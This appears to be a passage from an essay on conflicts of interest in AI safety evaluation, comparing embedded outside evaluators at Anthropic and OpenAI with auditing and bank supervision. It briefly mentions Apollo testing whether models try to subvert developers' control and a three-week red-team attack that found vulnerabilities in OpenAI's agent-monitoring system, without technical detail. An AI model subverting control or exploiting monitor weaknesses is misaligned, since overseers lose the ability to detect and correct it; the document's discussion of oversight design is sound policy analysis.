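Other professions often keep people out of decisions in which they have a financial stake, instead of trusting them to ignore that stake. American auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. Advisers to the US drug regulator generally can't take part in matters that affect their own finances, although the agency can grant waivers. The Federal Reserve has barred its senior officials from buying shares in individual companies since 2022. Scholl's proposal would bring frontier labs closer to this standard.

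The popularity of such rules doesn't show how well they work. Legislators often write them after a scandal, whether or not anyone has measured the bias, and when a rule covers a whole profession at once, there is no group without the rule for comparison. Banning auditors from owning shares in a client also leaves another conflict of interest in place, because the client pays the audit firm and the firm wants to keep the client. Loewenstein and colleagues describe how American regulators went further, taking steps that led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. But Moore and colleagues' experiment suggests that affiliation with a client can bias an auditor even without consulting work.

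Strict rules would also have a bigger downside in AI safety than in accountancy. Plenty of accountants have no connection to any given company, whereas many of the people who understand frontier models best work at the labs. If nobody with a past or present stake could evaluate a model, the remaining evaluators would be less biased but might miss more problems.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for this. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was already preparing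 to do embedded evaluations, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can then say publicly whether it thought the cuts were justified.

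Under Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That meets Scholl's objection for these six people. Some other organisations work under weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

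Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post examiners inside the largest banks. It admitted the parallel is imperfect. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, raised a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get rotating teams of examiners, and Krell thought six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

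METR's earlier work at OpenAI supports him. According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face and had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on terms that differ a good deal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers have, such as source code and training data.

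| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
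| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but concluded it fell well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and none had a good answer. All three researchers consider the agreements a retreat, though they have reason to think badly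 of OpenAI.

Apollo Research can publish two reports. It can repeat what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where the evidence is limited. But an assessor who wants to return next year still has a reason not to describe those limits too harshly.

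An evaluator that owns no shares can still have a financial interest in a lab. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An individual assessor might also hope for a job at the lab. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its rules for assessors. Such periods usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses.

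Outsiders have found problems that insiders missed. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported in October that they had discovered new vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that OpenAI's staff were biased, since a new perspective and three weeks set aside for the task might have been enough to find the vulnerabilities.

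Embedded evaluators can drift too. The six at Anthropic work in its offices alongside its staff, whose opinions can influence them. Rotating the evaluators, as bank regulators do, would limit this but also remove people just as they had learned how the company works.

Outside evaluators could also help to measure drift in lab staff, because they see most of the same confidential evidence but own no shares in the lab. METR could record its evaluators' risk estimates before they enter a lab and again a year later, then compare the change with that of new recruits who started with the same estimates. If both groups fell from 20% to 13%, the evidence inside the lab might really be reassuring, although both groups could also have picked up the optimism of the people working there. If only the recruits' estimates fell, pay or the wish to justify the job would be a more likely explanation than the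 evidence.
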